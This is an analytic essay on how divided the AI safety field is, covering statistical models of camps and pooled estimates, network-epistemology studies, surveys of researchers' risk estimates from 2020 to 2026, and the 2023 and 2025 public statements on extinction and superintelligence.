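Setting cohesion aside, a divided field might still make fewer errors because its members hold more varied opinions. Suppose the true chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 60%, and 100 people, split into two camps of 50, estimate it. In case A, the camps disagree with each other, but members of the same camp hardly disagree at all. In case B, each camp contains the whole range of opinion.

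| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camp averages | 10% and 50% | 30% and 30% |
| Standard deviation inside each camp | 5 points | 20.6 points |
| Average variance within camps | 25 | 425 |
| Variance between camp averages | 400 | 0 |
| Total variance | 425 | 425 |
| Share of variance between camps | 94% | 0% |
| Independent opinions, at most | about 2 | 100 |
| Squared error of the pooled average | 900 | 900 |
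| Average squared error if each camp acts alone | 1,300 | 900 |

A survey that reported only the overall average and spread would give the same figures for both cases.

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples in which people from the same cluster resemble one another. If *n* people belong to clusters of size *m*, and *r* is the correlation between members of the same cluster, the sample is worth only this many independent opinions:

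*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With the between-camp share of variance as the correlation, the 100 opinions in case A are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 49 × 0.94), or about 2, independent opinions. Asking a third or a thirtieth member of the same camp would add almost no information. In case B the correlation is zero, so all 100 opinions count as independent.

The pooled average is nevertheless 30% in both cases, so it misses the truth by 30 points and has a squared error of 900. The social scientist Scott Page made the relevant identity well known:

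squared error of the crowd = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Here that is 1,325 − 425 = 900. Adding people with wild opinions raises the members' average error as well as the variance, so more diversity doesn't always make a crowd wiser, though people often take Page's result to mean that it does. Newcomers improve the crowd's estimate if they are about as accurate as the existing members and tend to err in a different direction. A larger variance alone doesn't show that the estimate has improved.

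The arrangement matters once the camps stop pooling their estimates. If each camp in case A acts on its own average, one is wrong by 50 points and the other by 10. Their squared errors are 2,500 and 100, which average 1,300. That is 400 more than the squared error of the pooled estimate, and the difference equals the variance between the camps whatever the true figure is. Division therefore helps the field's estimate only if someone combines the camps' estimates, for example through a survey, a forecasting exercise or an official who listens to both camps.

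Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the 100 people in case B were independent and had no common bias, their average would typically miss the truth by about two points. A miss of 30 points means that something is biasing them all in the same direction, perhaps a premise that nobody in either camp questions. The spread of their answers doesn't reveal this bias, so 100 is only an upper limit on the number of independent opinions. If an insular core supplied every camp with its basic premises, the field could look like case B and still be badly wrong.

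### Agreement and deference

Members of a camp can agree closely without deferring to one another. Fifty people may have worked through the same experiments and agree because the results are clear. If someone then finds a flaw in the experiments, people who examined the evidence can change their minds immediately, while people who deferred wait to hear from the person they trust. But until someone finds the flaw, both groups make the same error, so evidence that fifty people share should still count only once.

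Deference can also mislead people who reason perfectly well. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. You say red as well, because the first person alone must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels or outweighs your draw.

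But the second person may have drawn the same as you and followed the first. You can therefore learn less about each later person's marbles when they say "red", and soon people say red whatever they draw. The whole line can settle on the wrong colour even if all the marbles together pointed to the right one. Groups waste information this way in laboratory versions of the game. Some players follow their own draw instead of the crowd, which gives useful information to everyone behind them, but players also give too much weight to the later announcements.

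A newcomer to AI safety who learns what the best-known people think before forming an opinion is like someone late in the line. A thousand such newcomers would add very little to the field's knowledge, however able they were. Separate camps could help if each began without hearing the other. If two groups drawing marbles in different rooms reach different answers, they will know when they compare notes that at least one group is wrong. The camps in AI safety are less independent than that, because many of their leaders read the same websites and listened to the same people before they split.

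Conversation is also a poor way to pool opinions. If people repeatedly move towards the average opinion of those they talk to, the views of the best-connected people get counted many times. Zollman cites two experiments in which the group's estimate leaned towards the first guesses of the members with the most connections. An anonymous survey taken before any discussion avoids this problem.

### When fewer connections help

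A field doesn't always need a single answer. In case A, the camp that estimates 50% is wrong by only 10 percentage points, and it can prepare for a catastrophe while the other camp does something else. Pursuing several strategies may be more useful than agreeing on their average, especially if people learn by trying things.

Zollman explored this idea in 2007 and 2010 with computer models of researchers who share results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates the models with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time and that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact, it is slightly better. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and revises that confidence after seeing their own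 results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

Prescribing the old drug teaches the doctors nothing new, so if they all give up on the new drug, no further evidence arrives and they stay wrong. When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky run of patients can put them all off the new drug at once. When the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, fewer of them see the bad results, and someone is more likely to go on testing the new drug. Doctors in a ring learn more slowly but reach the right answer more often.

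Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the models with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually vanished. Zollman had given the new drug a success rate of 50.1%, barely better than the old drug's. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the advantage falls below two percentage points when the new drug works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The advantage also shrinks as the community grows or collects more data. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the fully connected community found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in every run. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected community.

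So fewer connections help when a small community has little data and its options are hard to tell apart. AI safety arguably fits that description, since evidence rarely settles which strategy works. Growth weakens the case for fewer connections, because in these models a larger community needs less protection from bad luck. More fundamentally, the doctors in the models get new results every round, as interpretability researchers do, but nobody can run repeated trials of whether superintelligence kills everyone. On that question, separate camps may preserve a variety of opinions without ever finding out which is right.

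The effect appears in experiments with people as well as in models. Zollman describes several in which groups searched for good solutions to a problem, and limiting what members could see of one another's work sometimes improved the result. But a field can keep several theories under study in ways that have fewer drawbacks. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some stubborn or exploratory researchers, or setting a standard for how much evidence a community needs before it drops a theory. The agent-foundations researchers who continued after MIRI lost hope resemble the doctor who goes on prescribing the new drug. Their persistence helps the rest of the field only if it yields results that other people can use.

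### How camps stop learning from one another

Zollman's doctors care only about finding the better drug. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to do what one's colleagues do. In their model, each person chooses the option with the higher value of:

expected success rate + *k* × (neighbours who chose it − neighbours who chose the other)

The number *k* measures how much people care about conforming. In randomly connected groups of ten, everyone ended up choosing the better option in 96% of runs when *k* was almost zero, but in only 55% when it was 0.1. Conformity did more harm when there were more options. With five to choose from and *k* at 0.5, groups settled on the best one 19% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random.

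Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated two tight cliques joined by a single link. When the wish to conform was strong enough, the cliques stayed divided in 25% to 50% of runs, one using the better option and the other the worse. In the clique using the worse option, the person with the outside link sees the other clique's results and comes to believe them, but keeps acting like the rest of the clique, so the others never see the better option tried. Charles Maitland, a Scottish surgeon of the early 1700s, was in a similar position. He knew smallpox inoculation worked because he had overseen it in Turkey, but he hesitated to perform it in front of other British doctors.

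A close friendship between a company researcher and someone at PauseAI is a link of this kind. The friends can pass information between the camps, but this changes little if the researcher won't repeat an awkward argument at work. High stakes may not make it easier to speak up. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment in which people were told that a task was important and could earn money for correct answers. These conditions made them conform less when the task was easy but more when it was hard, presumably because they were unsure of the hard answers and relied on one another.

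In the model in *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017), a community can split even when everyone sees everyone else's results and nobody cares about conforming. The model differs from Zollman's only in that people trust evidence less when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. At one setting, they ignore evidence from anyone whose beliefs are more than 50 points away from theirs.

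Suppose one researcher is 60% confident that a new method is better and another is 30% confident. The first tests the method ten times, and it succeeds seven times. The first researcher's confidence rises to 88%, while the second partly discounts the result and becomes only 45% confident. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second researcher will trust the next result even less and may eventually stop listening altogether.

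Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in a permanent split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the figures depend on the settings. The finding that stronger distrust left more people with false beliefs is more reliable. Milder distrust still let everyone agree in the end, but agreement took two or three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) likewise found that discounting neighbours' evidence delays agreement on the truth.

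Distrust can also link people's beliefs on separate questions. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models people who investigate several questions and mistrust anyone whose beliefs differ from theirs. They formed factions whose members agreed across the questions. In AI safety, this could mean that someone's opinion of a pause predicts their opinion of interpretability, even if neither has much bearing on the other. Members of a camp would then seem to share a coherent philosophy, though their agreement came only from whom they trusted.

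O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies. But one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects it of serving industry.

Everyone in their model reports results honestly, so it leaves out a good reason for distrust. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively published misleading findings, and the scientists who discounted its work were right. Pause campaigners also have some reason to be wary of AI companies' research, since the former OpenAI employee described communications staff combing through papers before publication. But it is dangerous to judge people's evidence by their opinions. It is better, though more work, to check whether a source's results keep differing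 from those of most other sources.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since each side may trust a moderate more than an opponent. Britain's AI Security Institute might be able to do this for some technical questions if both campaigners and company researchers accepted it as neutral.

### How like-minded groups grow more extreme

Distrust can keep camps apart, and talk inside a camp can lead its members to more extreme views than any of them began with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two main reasons for it. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and people who want the group's approval adjust their position once they see what the others think.

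Groups are also bad at bringing up facts that could correct their mistakes. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports on an analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time discussing information their members already share. Something only one person knows is less likely to come up, even though it is what the others need to hear.

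Suppose discussion moves the camps in case A from 10% and 50% to 5% and 55%, with the same spread inside each. The pooled average is still 30%. The total variance rises from 425 to 650, so by that measure the field is more diverse. But the average squared error of camps acting alone rises from 1,300 to 1,525, because the first camp's squared error increases by more than the second camp's decreases.

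Becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. Suppose two people each start with an estimate of 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. If the two pieces are independent, both people should move to about 84% after exchanging them. If both had instead read the same essay, they would have no new evidence to exchange and should stay at 70%.

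## What surveys show about disagreement within and between camps

The four accounts of how growth affected the field predict different patterns of opinion, and there have been enough surveys since 2020 to check some of the predictions. But none of the surveys sorted respondents by camp. The best substitute is a 2021 survey that published respondents' employers next to their answers, though it came two years before the first pause campaign.

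### A small field that already disagreed

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations how AI might bring about an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had caused it:

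- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*
- many systems learn to seek influence and then escape human control
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about
- AI makes a war between humans far worse
- someone misuses AI deliberately

The median answers for the five scenarios were almost equal, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios", but individual respondents did not think the scenarios equally likely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

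Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely the *Superintelligence* scenario was, though it was one of the field's original stories. People who simply deferred to the founders would not have done that. But Clarke and colleagues note that some respondents may still find the scenario plausible and expect another catastrophe to come first. The median respondent still gave half the total probability to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems with the wrong goals cause the disaster.

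The following May, a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and 44 replied. The first question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. The second was how likely the same loss is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%.

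Many respondents warned that their numbers were unstable. One answered the second question with a range, "0.1 to 0.9". Another said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move their answer by tens of percentage points. Some of the spread is therefore noise in each person's own opinion rather than disagreement between people.

### Dividing the 2021 answers by employer

The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can split the variance into differences within employers and differences between them. Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 27 named an employer. Their answers to the second question are below.

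| Employer | People | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 66–98% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 6–50% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 27% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 2–30% |
| None given | 16 | 45% | 3–95% |

Among the 27 people, the total variance is 722, of which 441, or 61%, lies between employers. Nearly all of that 441 comes from MIRI rather than from a wider sorting of the field into camps. MIRI's lowest answer was higher than the highest answer from any other named employer. Without MIRI's five people, the total variance falls to 337, of which 36, or 11%, lies between employers. Dividing the same 22 people into four groups at random would put about 14% of the variance between groups on average. So outside MIRI, there was no detectable link between people's employers and their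 answers.

The first question gives a similar result, with 58% of the variance between employers when MIRI is included and 19% when it is not.

The kind of work people did made even less difference to their answers. The 26 people who did only technical research gave a mean answer of 42% to the second question, and the 10 who did only governance or strategy research gave 32%. The difference between these two groups accounted for 3% of the variance, again about what chance would produce. In 2021, technical researchers and governance specialists, who belong to different camps today, did not hold distinct opinions about the size of the risk.

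These groups are very small, and the 16 people who named no employer may include more from MIRI. Fewer than four in ten of those invited replied. The surveyor also suspected that some respondents had been influenced by an online discussion in which the surveyor argued that the risk was high. The exact split of 61% is therefore unreliable. These problems are much less likely to explain the gap between MIRI and the other named employers, because the two sets of answers do not overlap.

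In 2021 the field thus had one distinct minority and a majority whose disagreements cut across every grouping the survey recorded. MIRI had been the main centre for agent foundations research, and its founder, Yudkowsky, had argued longest that AI would probably kill everyone, so the data can't show whether its staff differed because of theory or loyalty. The data also can't show whether MIRI's researchers came to agree with Yudkowsky after they arrived or joined because they already did.

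### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, which FAR.AI published in 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts a standard list of questions between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer met more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and concluded that outsiders may underestimate how divided the field is on many important questions.

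Seven of the experts thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a larger language model with some adjustments, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Four thought an extremely rapid leap from human-level AI to superintelligence likely, and one thought it unlikely. The mistakes they saw in the field's past included supporting the leading AI companies and advocating an unhelpful pause. Some also thought the field had been too insular and had not encouraged enough independent thought.

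The interviewer made disagreement easier to find by choosing people partly for their diversity of opinion and asking them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. The counts are minimums because not every topic came up in every conversation. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The interviews show that senior people seriously disagreed, but they cannot show how common this was because the sample was chosen partly for variety.

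Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, tested how well researchers knew one another's opinions. They work at AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. About 125 alignment researchers rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted how the community as a whole would answer. Comparing the two sets of answers reveals pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members think.

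| Topic | What respondents predicted | What respondents said for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, within five years | The community expects it | Most did not expect it |
| Alignment research and making AI more capable | The community sees them as incompatible goals | Most did not |
| The quality that makes someone most effective | High intelligence, about 2.5 times as often as people actually chose it | More often a strong work ethic, collaboration or people skills than predicted |
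| Whether alignment should draw on more disciplines | A lukewarm response | More than 55% agreed |
| Which research directions are most promising | Testing models and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |

On the first three topics, respondents thought the community was closer to its public stereotype than their own answers showed. They expected their colleagues to think that AGI was very near, that helping AI progress was unacceptable, and that raw intelligence mattered most. This resembles the illusion of unanimity on Janis's list. If you doubt that AGI will arrive within five years and think you are in a minority, you have a reason to keep quiet, and your silence makes others more likely to misjudge what their colleagues believe.

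They were probably accurate about research directions because papers, job advertisements and grants show what the field thinks is worth working on. Their errors about timing may arise because they mostly hear the opinions of people who choose to write about it, and someone who expects AGI within three years has more reason to write than someone with no strong view.

One respondent to the 2020 survey later described feeling uneasy about putting 65% on outcomes that they expected a number of reputable effective altruists to put at only 10%. The respondent gave their true figure because they believed the survey was anonymous. In two conversations with people who might have found high numbers off-putting, they noticed afterwards that they had given estimates that were unusually low for them.

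The AE Studio data have weaknesses. Nearly all respondents came through a LessWrong post, so the sample leaves out most people who joined the field by other routes. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent and donated $3,720, enough for 93 people, so some of the roughly 125 respondents may not have been eligible. Berg and colleagues say stricter exclusions leave the main results unchanged.

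A more serious problem is that "the community as a whole" is vague. Respondents may have pictured the field's best-known figures and judged their views correctly. Even so, regular readers of the field's main forum should have been better placed than most to know the field's opinions. If they misjudged their colleagues, people with less contact probably did no better.

About two-thirds of the respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development. This result fits the complaint Leahy and Gabe made the year before, that many people privately wanted AI progress to slow but did not say so loudly enough. The result doesn't confirm their accusation of lying, because "slowing" includes much milder policies than the halt they had in mind, and the respondents were not hiding their views.

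### The summit of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small, invitation-only Summit on Existential Security for leading figures in existential risk work. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 meeting, and 59 gave permission to publish their answers.

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and a standard deviation of 24 points. Nine people said 70% or more. Some of this disagreement was about the meaning of "disempowerment". One person didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even with today's kind of human gone. Another put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad in itself.

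The attendees agreed much more closely about timing. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That survey asked about a more demanding milestone and came more than two years earlier, but the attendees were probably also more inclined to expect AGI soon, since people who think it is generations away seldom choose to work on its dangers.

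People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. Two attendees could agree that AGI would arrive in 2033 and still differ by 50 percentage points on the chance that humanity would survive it.

Respondents' AGI timelines mattered more to how they wanted resources allocated. The organisers asked whether people tackling existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving it more resources, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards giving it fewer. Respondents agreed far more about the danger that a small group of humans might use AI to seize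 power, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it.

One critic thought the result on misaligned AI came partly from how attendees read the question. Some may have wanted every area to grow, while others assumed a fixed total, so more for one problem meant less for another. The slightly negative average could then reflect these different readings as much as a judgement about misaligned AI.

The same critic objected mainly to the guest list. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle in effective altruism, gave them essays by some of the circle's most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

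An organiser agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, and confirmed that some popular essays had urged more attention to human takeover. But the organiser thought the critic overestimated the essays' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Disagreements about how to spend the field's resources were also part of the reason for the survey. Overall, the organiser thought the leaders held a wide range of views.

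Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because several groups that worry about existential risk lie outside the circle in question. The commenter named five:

- people around MIRI
- people around PauseAI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- researchers who study many interacting AI systems or the social and political side of safety
- people around Anthropic, who tend to look more favourably on racing to build advanced AI

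One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The commenter was less worried about head counts than about whether the organisers had invited the few strongest critics of the prevailing view from each group, and guessed that the summit would rate "not great, not terrible" on that.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 25% as the field's opinion. Its effect on the question of conformity depends on who attended. If nearly all the attendees came from one circle, that circle alone contained estimates from 5% to 95%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that camps have become internally uniform. If several camps were well represented, some of the spread lies between them, and the circle may be more uniform than the full range suggests. The organisers did not publish attendees' affiliations, so nobody else can work out the split.

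The survey is a poor measure of agreement on basic premises. People who believed that AI posed no serious risk to humanity's future were unlikely to be invited, which largely explains why the lowest answer was 5%.

### Researchers and forum readers in 2026

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) is a research group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh wrote that many people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. This suggests that pluralistic ignorance persisted two years after AE Studio's survey.

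A panel of 14 researchers rated 14 statements from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then cast 1,444 votes on those statements and one more, using the same scale. According to CaML, the two groups differed most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. The panel leaned towards the view that work on s-risks was more valuable at the margin than work on existential risk (+1.2), while the readers leaned against it (−1.2).

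A forum member pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animals or digital minds, and that at least two more focused on suffering. Far fewer than half of alignment's core researchers work on these topics. CaML accepted the criticism. The gap between the panel and readers on this statement therefore mostly reflects whom CaML asked.

The panel's internal disagreement is more informative. Its answers on s-risks had a standard deviation of 3.2, about what an even spread across all 11 points of the scale would give. On whether deceptive AIs could hide from interpretability tools, 84% of the readers agreed, while the panel was nearly balanced at +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Several panellists said the answer depended on details such as how developers train the model. The readers agreed with each other more than the researchers did on this question, which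 is the reverse of what one would expect if specialists set a line and everyone else followed it. But a panel of 14 people chosen by one organisation can't support a general conclusion.

Some of the disagreement was again about words. A commenter on CaML's poll said their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on how terms such as "AGI" and "animal suffering" were defined. Another respondent changed an answer considerably after learning what the question meant. CaML found that people who agreed that the field neglects non-human suffering were more likely to compare the attention it gets with how much suffering there is, and those who disagreed compared it with how much ordinary people care, so the two groups could have answered differently even if they agreed on the facts.

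### The boundary with the rest of AI research

Two studies find sharp divisions, but both divide the AI safety field from its neighbours and not one camp from another.

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers and professionals for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. The respondents formed two clusters of belief. Those in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people can simply switch off an AI that behaves badly. Those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Safety researchers' agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

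Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people. The results for the larger groups are more reliable, and they suggest what views recruits from mainstream machine learning may hold. Among the academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. This is the argument that an AI with almost any goal will seek power and resist being switched off, and the field has long relied on it. Agreement on the field's premises will weaken if recruits from this population keep their opinions when they start to publish on safety, but it need not weaken if the field attracts only people who already share the premises or teaches them to newcomers.

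The other study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured who works with whom, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, 83.1% of the ties between co-authors stayed within safety or within ethics. Connections between the two sides depended on few people, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties within each side rose to 90.7%.

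The method probably makes the divide look deeper than it is. Roytburg and Miller matched each paper against a list of safety keywords and a list of ethics keywords, and scored it by the share of its matches that came from the safety list. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They then combined the scores of each author's papers into a score for that author. Co-authors share at least one paper, so they automatically share part of their score. One of their tests, shuffling the labels at random, does not remove this effect. By their figures, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record.

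Even if the 83% were exact, it would describe only the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The data don't show whether company researchers talk to pause campaigners, because campaigners rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. The finding is still relevant to insulation from outsiders, one of Janis's conditions for groupthink. The safety field has grown alongside many researchers who have long criticised its assumptions, and its members seldom write papers with them.

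### Why the surveys do not make a trend

The risk estimates from 2020, 2021 and 2026 can be compared because one of the 2020 survey's organisers later gave its results for the overall chance of catastrophe.

| | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 75 of 135 invited researchers | 44 of about 117 invited researchers | 59 summit attendees |
| Event | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse | Drastic loss because AI does not do what its deployers intended | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause |
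| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 34% |
| Standard deviation | Not published | 29 points | 24 points |

These results are hard to read as a trend, because fear would have had to triple in nine months and then ease slightly over five years in which AI advanced enormously. The tripling is especially suspicious because the 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe, so its answers should have been higher than those of 2021. The two surveys also drew on several of the same organisations.

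People who discussed the discrepancy at the time thought the sample and the answer format had both contributed. Of the respondents who named an employer, one of 43 worked at MIRI in 2020, compared with five of 27 in 2021. The 2020 survey also made people choose from a list of probabilities, while the 2021 survey let them write in their own. The list had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

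If MIRI's share of the people who named an employer in 2021 had been one in 43, as in 2020, and everyone's opinions had stayed the same, the mean would have been 29% instead of 37%, and the standard deviation 20 points instead of 27. Including or leaving out a few people from one organisation can therefore change the apparent spread of opinion by more than the difference between 2021 and 2026. The commenter thought the summit might have missed several groups, including MIRI and PauseAI, so the smaller spread in 2026 is no evidence that the field has converged.

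Other details of the wording also affect the spread. A reader of the 2021 results suggested asking people for two figures, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also considered others' beliefs, and predicted that the second set would vary less. If so, a survey like *Big Picture AI Safety*, which tells people not to defer, will find more disagreement than one that gives no such instruction, even among the same people.

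The threshold for a catastrophe varies widely too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the end of humanity. The study used the Delphi method, in which people see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and may revise their answers. Anonymity protects them from pressure by eminent colleagues, but seeing others' reasons may bring their final answers closer together than if they had each answered once, alone.

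### What happens to the four accounts

The surveys best support the view that the disagreements are older than the field's growth. In 2020 and 2021, when the field had a few hundred people, its members already disagreed about which catastrophe to expect, and their estimates of its likelihood ranged from about 2% to 98%. No later survey found a clearly wider range. There is less support for the idea that growth brought these old disagreements into the open. If it had, people should have known about them, but in 2024 many alignment researchers still misjudged what their colleagues thought.

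These results somewhat weaken the idea that one community became several, at least in its strongest form. That idea predicts that opinions inside each camp have become more alike. The summit's critics themselves described the attendees as mostly one circle, yet those attendees disagreed about the risk almost as much as possible. They also divided over money according to when they expected AGI. The 2021 answers do contain one case of a community apart. MIRI's staff agreed that the risk was high, and nobody from another named employer gave an answer as high as the lowest from MIRI. If other groups have since separated in the same way, these surveys would probably have missed it, because none of them sampled pause campaigners as a group. The surveys also measured beliefs about risk far more often than opinions about a pause or about working for AI companies, which are what the camps argue about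 most.

The surveys offer almost no evidence that opinion widened everywhere. The spread did not visibly grow between 2021 and 2026, but the people most likely to have widened it are recent authors with no tie to the old organisations, who are hard to reach through a LessWrong post or a summit invitation. Field's results suggest that many of their colleagues in machine learning doubt the premises of AI safety, but it is unknown whether these authors do too.

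The surveys hardly test whether the core stayed insular, since they mostly sampled people who already took existential risk seriously. The summit's results fit the idea of an insular core reasonably well, because attendees agreed closely that AGI was near and disagreed widely about what would follow. But the results would look the same if each attendee had reached those conclusions independently. To distinguish these explanations, a survey would have to ask people why they hold their premises and ask them again after the evidence changed, and none of these surveys did that.

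## What conflict between camps did to shared consensus

People in AI safety can agree on how grave the risk is, what to do about it, or whom to trust without agreeing on the other two. Most people in the field have continued to agree since 2023 that the risk is grave. They never agreed on a remedy, although their disagreement has narrowed since the summer of 2026. Trust in the AI companies has fallen, partly because of the quarrels and partly because of what the companies did.

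### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Few people at the leading companies had signed the pause letter.

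Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he had kept the center's *Statement on AI Risk* to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers. One aim given in the preamble is likewise to create common knowledge of how many experts take the worst risks seriously. Such knowledge counters pluralistic ignorance, and a very short statement helps create it because people can show that they are worried without defending a policy.

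The same brevity limits what the signatures prove. The signatories did agree on how serious the problem was, but the sentence contains no probability, deadline or action. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 95%. A campaigner could sign because she wanted AI development to stop, and a chief executive because he thought his company would build AI more safely than its rivals.

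### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released a statement with a more definite demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories and describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

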